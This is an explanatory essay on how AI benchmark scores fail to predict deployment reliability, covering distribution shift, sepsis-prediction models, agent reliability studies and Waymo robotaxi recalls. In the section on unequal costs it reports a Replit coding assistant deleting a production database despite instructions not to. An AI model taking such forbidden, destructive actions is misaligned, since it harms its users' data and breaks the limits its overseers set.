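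Fine-tuning can undo the gain, even as the benchmark score rises. When Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet, and fell by 4.7 points on a collection of art and other renditions. Fang and colleagues cite later work that found effective robustness declines almost steadily during fine-tuning.

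Fine-tuning can still be reasonable despite this pattern. For example, a hospital whose scanners and patients rarely change may prefer the higher local score. But it should repeat any tests on outside data after fine-tuning, because results for the original model may no longer apply.

### Are the shifted tests still unfamiliar?

A collection of sketches is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but it may not be for a network trained on much of the web. Radford and colleagues raised this objection themselves, writing that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem and instead relies on the hope that all data will be "effectively in-distribution". They called that assumption naive and cited the MNIST collection of handwritten digits as an example. CLIP read digitally printed text well, but its training data contained almost no images like those in MNIST. It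 identified only 88% of the digits, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision," the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a search for test images that had leaked into the model's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out leaked images as the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy, but the model could still have benefited from thousands of training images that resemble the test images without duplicating them.

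Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing such images and retraining. They started with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet's training set. For each sketch in a test collection, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

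The retrained model's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14% on sketches. The deleted images therefore accounted for roughly 5 points of the original model's 36-point lead over such a model.

Training images that closely resemble the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the experiment does not show that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data, because many sketches remained there. For a test sketch of a dog, the researchers removed similar dog sketches but not necessarily sketches of cats or chairs. They explain that removing every sketch would require a precise definition of a sketch, and it is unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object should count.

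CLIP's advantage also depends on the type of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed that CLIP models beat standard ones on natural shifts, but found that they were generally no more robust to the other types it tested.

### When the correlation breaks down

Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, contains tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and photograph tissue differently. The task is to detect breast cancer. When Miller and colleagues tested models on a hospital missing from the training data, those with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs, so random differences between copies of a model, which D'Amour and colleagues studied, cannot fully explain it. Training on heavily altered versions of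 the images reduced but did not eliminate the variation.

Miller and colleagues developed a theory of when to expect a line. They picture two classes of data as two round clouds of points, which a model separates with a flat boundary. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes their centres in a random direction. If the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a given model uses, so the push hardly matters. They prove that

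Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into standard deviations. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model at 97.7% (two standard deviations) falls to 1.4 standard deviations, or 91.9%, and one at 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The proof fails if the shift affects models in different ways. For example, an attacker might tailor the push to a particular model. A model's earlier training data might also contain information about the shift, which could explain how some models rise above the line. Noise can also break the pattern if it changes the shape of the clouds and not only their size. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with noise that was equal in all directions, and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

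A model with higher accuracy on ordinary data can have lower accuracy under distribution shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that this can happen when the training data contain errors and there are many nuisance features (features irrelevant to the task). They also proved that a linear classifier's error after a shift must be large under certain conditions.

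A nuisance feature can cause errors on new data without affecting the ordinary test. Suppose a model gives ill patients a score of +2 and healthy ones −2, adds w times the brightness of a mark on the image, and diagnoses illness if the total is positive. At the old hospital the brightness is always about 0, so w makes no difference. At the new hospital the brightness is 3. With w = 0.1, a healthy patient scores −1.7 and gets the right diagnosis, but with w = 1 the score is +1 and the diagnosis is wrong. If some training labels are wrong, a model may give weight to such marks to fit those labels. If the same training also teaches it more about the disease, its accuracy on the ordinary test can rise while its accuracy at the new hospital falls.

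Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models and Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifiers showed a similar conflict, because a feature that raised their scores on the ordinary test became misleading after the shift.

### Robots: LIBERO-Pro2.0

More recent tests cover systems that act. LIBERO is a widely used set of tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move objects on a table, and many systems now score close to 100% on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts (such as a moved object or camera), and 20 that occur mid-task (such as a blocked path or delayed actions). The study tested 17 policies, the models that choose a robot's actions, on eight tasks.

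On the unchanged tasks, the policies succeeded between 64% and 98.5% of the time. Static shifts lowered their success rates by 25 to 42 percentage points, and mid-task shifts by 17 to 33. Some robots made the usual grasping motion even after the target object had been removed, or followed almost the same path when the instruction was meaningless. This resembles the CoinRun agent running past the coin, though according to the study, such examples do not prove that the policies had memorised their training.

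Success on the unchanged LIBERO tasks can identify a poor policy, but it is a weak guide for choosing among the best. Calculated from the published scores, its correlation with average success under static shifts is about 0.89 across all 17 policies. Much of that correlation comes from a few weak policies. Among the 12 policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the unchanged tasks, it is only about 0.53. For instance, FastWAM scored 97.8% on the unchanged tasks and 55.9% under static shifts, while MolmoAct2 scored 97.2% and 71.2%.

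An average across shifts can hide near-total failure on one of them. On the only static shift in how actions are executed, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while the other two succeeded 72% and 87% of the time. Success also depended on when the change happened. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6% of attempts when the camera changed before the task began and in 61% when it changed partway through. When the place where it had to put an object moved, it succeeded in 57% of attempts if the move came before the task and in 29% if it came partway through.

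The study also combined shifts. Five policies each succeeded at least 69% of the time under either of two static shifts alone, but only 9% to 13% of the time under both together. If the failures were independent, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time under one shift and 92.5% under the other should succeed about 65% of the time under both. However, all five combined scores are close to one task in eight, so the combination may have made seven of the eight tasks nearly impossible for any of these policies. In that case, the scores would be little help in comparing them.

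Extra training helped. The researchers fine-tuned the policy π0.5 on examples of five kinds of shift and tested it on different tasks with the same kinds of shift. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With an obstacle in the path, it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a changed camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. These results show that a policy can apply what it learns about a shift to new tasks, but not that it can handle a new kind of shift.

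### Predicting traffic: ControlledShifts

A driverless car has to predict where nearby vehicles and people will go, and where its own path fits among theirs. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested prediction models by dividing about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo, a driverless car company, in three ways. Each time, they kept an unusual 15% for testing. These scenes had the most irrelevant road users (whom they then deleted), the most safety-relevant interactions, or distinctive road layouts. For comparison, they also divided the scenes at random.

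The table shows the distance in metres between each model's best prediction and the true final position. The simple baseline uses only the car's own past movement and ignores the map and other road users.

| Model | Random split | Irrelevant road users | Safety-relevant scenes | Road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.33 | 2.94 | 2.36 | 2.93 |
| AutoBot | 2.50 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 3.46 |
| MTR | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.52 | 3.49 |
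| SceneTransformer | 4.33 | 5.45 | 4.14 | 4.56 |
| Simple baseline | 10.69 | 12.76 | 11.29 | 7.68 |

By this measure, the models rank in the same order in every column, much as they did on ImageNetV2, but the gaps between them change considerably. Wayformer and AutoBot have nearly the same error on the random split, but in safety-relevant scenes AutoBot's error is about a metre larger than Wayformer's.

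The models rank differently when compared on predicted near-collisions. In the safety-relevant scenes, AutoBot predicted a path within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path in 3.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the simple baseline and 6.6% for Wayformer. A developer who chose Wayformer because it predicts positions most accurately overall would get about twice as many predicted near-collisions as with AutoBot.

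Navarro and colleagues combine five measures into two scores. Quality compares a model's errors with those of the simple baseline, and stability compares them with the same model's errors on the random split. The two rankings are nearly opposite. Wayformer has the highest quality, while the baseline has the highest stability and the lowest quality. The baseline ignores the map, so changes in the roads affect it less, but its predictions are still several metres worse. Stability, like effective robustness, is therefore a poor reason on its own to choose a model. The researchers trained each model only once per split, so small differences may be due to chance.

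### Which shifts does a benchmark cover?

The correlation is most dependable when a shift makes the task harder for all models in a similar way, as with a re-created test set or later satellite images. It is least dependable when models with similar scores rely on different features and the shift changes only some of those features. Developers often cannot tell which case they face until they have labelled data from the new setting, which also lets them measure accuracy there directly.

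A benchmark made of many shifts reduces this problem, but people still have to choose the shifts. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that other shifts would remain a concern even if a model solved all of theirs. ControlledShifts can withhold only scenes that Waymo's cars have already recorded, and it sorts them by a property that someone thought to measure. The reviewers of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* removed tasks that a robot could not physically complete. This makes the scores fair, but it also means the benchmark does not test whether a robot stops when its task becomes impossible.

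A benchmark's shifts also aren't a random sample of all those that might occur, so developers can't use them to calculate a margin of error for new shifts. They can do this for future X-rays from one source because they can draw test images from it at random. A robot that copes with 40 of the 42 shifts in a benchmark doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of coping with the next one it meets.

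## How does failure in deployment differ from error on a benchmark?

On a benchmark, every case usually counts equally, is independent of the others and has a known answer. In deployment, some errors do far more damage than others, and a widely used system encounters rare situations every day. Its outputs can change the cases it receives next, the correct answer may arrive months later or never, and thousands of copies may fail in the same week. A system can therefore do serious harm even if its test score was accurate and the distribution has not shifted.

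### Unequal costs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI agents that manage an organisation's files, both with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Their accuracy scores do not reflect this difference in severity. Real agents have destroyed data too. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

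In medicine, a missed case and a false alarm also have very different consequences. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The table below is based on their figures.

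| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of its alerts was correct. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It still classified 80% of hospital stays correctly. A program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93% of stays while missing every case of sepsis, so accuracy is close to useless here.

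Correct alerts also differ in value. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183 did not, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as an input. If a patient's score rises because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics, the model looks good in a test but gives the doctor no new information. An X-ray model that detects the chest tube instead of the collapsed lung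 has the same problem.

### Exposure to rare cases

Suppose a situation arises in 0.1% of cases and a system fails half of them. These failures lower its average accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, which few developers would notice, and a random test set of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of not including the situation at all. But if the system is used 500,000 times a week, it will face the situation about 500 times a week and fail about 250 of them, or about 13,000 a year.

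A developer can increase the harm a system does while improving its benchmark score. Suppose a new version lowers the error rate on ordinary cases by 0.1 percentage points but fails every rare case. Its accuracy rises by about 0.05 percentage points, and each week it makes about 500 fewer ordinary errors and 250 more rare ones. If a rare error does more than twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the new version does more harm overall. Deleting a database, for example, does far more than twice as much harm as wording a reply badly.

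### Outputs that change later inputs

A model's answer to one image in a test set doesn't change the next image, but an agent works with the files it has just edited and the messages it has just sent. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't repair mistakes, it completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. Agents do repair some mistakes, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became argumentative or declared its love for users in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

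A model that only gives advice can change its later inputs through the people who act on that advice. Epic's sepsis model now has this problem. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated this version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

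| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But hospitals cannot copy one another's settings, because with Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are right less often than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth, which is the effect of label shift. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours.

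The first version's performance had varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

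The second version's own alerts may have inflated its results. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were failing and staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can lead a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may meet the definition, and the false alarm then counts as a correct prediction.

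Wong and colleagues (2026) give two reasons not to worry too much about the alerts' effect on the comparison. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the second version, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the first. These points are reasonable, but during the study the first version ran silently and staff received only the second version's alerts. Any such effect would therefore have favoured the second version.

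### Correct answers that arrive late or never

The same definition leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated for it. If the model and the doctors both miss a case, the records list the patient as free of sepsis and the lack of an alert counts as correct. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. Excluding them is a fair way to evaluate the model, but they made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and the hospital still has to treat them.

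In deployment, the correct answer is sometimes available only after a delay. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate whether each of more than 5 million veterans will be hospitalised or die within 90 days, so nobody can fully check a score until 90 days have passed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines the scores from each December. The table shows the results when the algorithm flagged the 10% of veterans with the highest estimated risk.

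| Date of score | Veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | Accuracy | Flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 89.9% | 18.3% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 89.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because most veterans are unflagged and stay out of hospital. Precision, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died, fell by four percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant 18,288 more false positives. Much of the fall occurred because the algorithm always flags a tenth of veterans, so when fewer people go to hospital, more of the flags are false.

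Kolla and colleagues linked the drift mainly to the Covid-19 pandemic and found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. The pandemic was probably not the only cause. In their yearly figures, about two thirds of the fall in precision had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, and the 90-day period for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to affect American hospitals. Retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

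Clinical models do not always deteriorate this way. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* retested a model for Covid-19 patients on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals, and its performance fell only modestly on most measures. Precision again fell more, because fewer patients were dying or needing ventilators. A model can still rank patients well after such a change, but its risk estimates and alert thresholds may need adjusting.

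### Copies that fail together

If the 250 weekly failures in the earlier example were independent, there would be about 36 a day, and the total in most weeks would be between 220 and 280. But if the rare situation were a snowstorm, all 500 cases could arise in one city on one afternoon. Average accuracy over the year would be the same, but a support team that can handle 36 failures a day could not handle 250 in a few hours.

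Epic's first sepsis model shows how the behavior of a model's copies can change together. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it used fixed coefficients, so every hospital ran the same formula. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

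Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that cannot explain the whole rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. Instead, alerts rose to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

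Wong, Cao and colleagues showed that the copies changed together, but they did not measure accuracy and so did not establish that all the copies failed. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The pattern was less uniform at smaller hospitals. Training the second version locally should make its copies less alike, though they still share a design and a list of inputs.

Models from different companies can also fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that require visual intuition, and sorted their failures into eleven causes. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Chance would produce much less agreement, since the most common cause accounted for only 21% of all failures. The agreement may partly reflect the tasks, because models that fail a puzzle with only one difficult feature will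 tend to fail for the same reason.

A company that uses one model to check another should not multiply their error rates, because the models may fail on the same cases. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time will both be wrong on 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but on 5% if they fail on exactly the same cases.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably a system performs, separately from average accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

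Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made some of the agents' tools fail, and changed details such as date formats and field names. To measure whether outcomes were consistent, they calculated

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. Suppose two agents both have 60% accuracy. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, C is 1. If the other succeeds on three attempts out of five at every task, C is 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find out which tasks to keep away from it.

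The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks.

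Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, but Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only a small part of what can change in practice. The fault test was also mild. They injected faults into 20% of calls, but in their pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. A fault would therefore reach the agent in only about 2% of calls.

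Rewording the instructions mattered more. It had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but accuracy on GAIA fell sharply for several. This is probably because a customer service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent on the open web may run a completely different search if it reads the question slightly differently.

Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but they did not always predict better which tasks they would fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone decide which results to check. On GAIA, the models' ability to separate successes from failures did not noticeably improve, and it worsened in some of the most recent models.

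The consistency measure may hide some progress. An agent that fails a task on all five attempts scores 1, while a better model that succeeds on four of the five scores 0.36. This could help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised would learn more from the share of tasks it completes on every attempt.

### Why safety stays out of the average

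Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A violation is a breach of a set rule, such as changing a booking without permission. GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the violations, and the worst one in each task received a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The researchers keep the safety score out of the overall average because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon". Suppose an agent scores 0.80 each on consistency, robustness and predictability but causes catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99, and including it would raise the overall average from 0.80 to about 0.85.

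They therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. This is the right choice, but the safety score has a similar weakness. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that causes catastrophes in 1%. Because severity is capped at 1, a deleted database can count at most four times as much as a minor violation. If losses are heavy-tailed, the number of severe violations is more informative than the score. On τ-bench, severe violations were rare and the newest models had fewer violations overall. The most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

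Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit incident and two others before release. This is plausible, but they matched their measures to the incidents afterwards, when it was already clear what to look for.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can tell in advance where they will fail, unless that accuracy is 100%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that making models more capable would be enough if it produced an agent that always succeeded, since that agent would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue that current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

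The objection is stronger for a company with one fixed, fairly easy task, because harder benchmarks are irrelevant to it and better models may bring its failure rate close to zero. But whether that rate is low enough depends on how often the system is used and how serious each failure is.

The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each, and the 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The researchers used the models' least random setting where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also explain that their scores are not probabilities of failure. Engineers can calculate these for a machine with a known pattern of use, but nobody can yet specify the full range of requests that a general-purpose agent will receive.

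### Consistency on easy questions

Models can be inconsistent on easier tasks too. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared models' answers to benchmark questions with their answers to reworded versions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the median model got 93.8% right. But 18% of its correct answers became wrong in at least one rewording, and 64% of its wrong answers became right in at least one. Answers changed in both directions on all six benchmarks, so the original wording did not consistently help or hurt the models. An average score can therefore be unbiased but still poorly predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly when someone rewords it.

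*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five solved at least one question in every group, so they mostly had the ability but did not apply it every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

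Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still more relevant to a company that wants to automate a multi-step process without human checks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

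Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and its results do not mean that leading models fail one in seven everyday requests. How often users encounter these weak spots depends on their tasks. They may come up every day for someone who asks a model to read gauges in photographs, but rarely for someone who uses it to edit text.

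## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. On city streets, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. But in the year starting in December 2025, the company had to explain why its cars had passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater, entered closed freeway lanes and blocked streets during a power cut.

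Each failure could be a rare situation that engineers could have foreseen, a distribution shift that the company caused by expanding its service, a correlated failure, or a black swan. Some cases fit more than one description.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58.

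The human figure comes from police records for the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo raises this rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so most of the advantage would remain.

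Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The table compares the two analyses for injury crashes and gives human rates per million miles.

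| City | Human rate, Waymo | Reduction, Waymo | Human rate, IIHS | Reduction, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 77% |
| All cities studied | 3.77 | 82% | 1.49 | 81% |

The overall reductions are nearly the same, but the human crash rates used to calculate them differ. In Phoenix, the adjustment for unreported crashes explains the whole difference. In San Francisco, it would raise the IIHS rate only from 1.27 to about 1.9, far below the human rate of 6.71 that Waymo used. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to busy central streets, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is reasonable, since its cars drive on those streets, but the size of the advantage in a single city depends heavily on this choice.

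Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were at risk of injury. They add that crashing less often than humans does not make a system "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises the federal reporting system, which does not require companies to report their mileage. Without Waymo's voluntary figures, nobody could have calculated its crash rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

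The average also leaves out most of the failures that worried regulators. It excludes freeways and counts only crashes, so it doesn't change when a car blocks a fire engine or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Even a new kind of crash could be hard to notice in the average. If Waymo's cars had caused ten more injury crashes near school buses, the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

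### Stopped school buses

American drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive past the stop arm.

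Waymo gave this explanation to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It filed a recall in December. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a formal defect report and a software update that doesn't require taking the car to a garage.

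A stopped school bus is foreseeable and not very rare. The defect came from a change the company made to the model, while the roads stayed the same, so this was not a distribution shift in the usual sense. Testing whether the software could recognise a school bus would have missed the defect, because the cars did recognise the bus and stop. Every car with the new software had the same defect, so the failure was also correlated.

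The violations continued after the update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made major improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

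At least one later violation would have happened even if the August defect had been perfectly repaired. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then moved off after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. The other violations may have been caused by a faulty repair, other defects or more human mistakes, but NHTSA has not yet determined which.

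### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car off the road.

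The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The software included impassable water as a possibility, so the flood was a known unknown in Dietterich's terms.

The situation was therefore rare but foreseeable. Expansion played some part, because Waymo had started carrying passengers in San Antonio only that year. But heavy rain isn't unique to San Antonio, and the defect affected all 3,791 cars in the recall. Waymo immediately restricted where and when its cars could drive if faster roads were at higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent fix. By October, it said it had fixed the problem.

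On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at about 11 a.m. These incidents are weak evidence that the earlier repair had failed, because the recall concerned faster roads. They suggest that flooding remains a problem for these cars in more than one setting.

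### Freeway construction zones

Waymo extended its freeway service to San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

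One passenger told CBS that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police pursued it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars entered construction zones in May: the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

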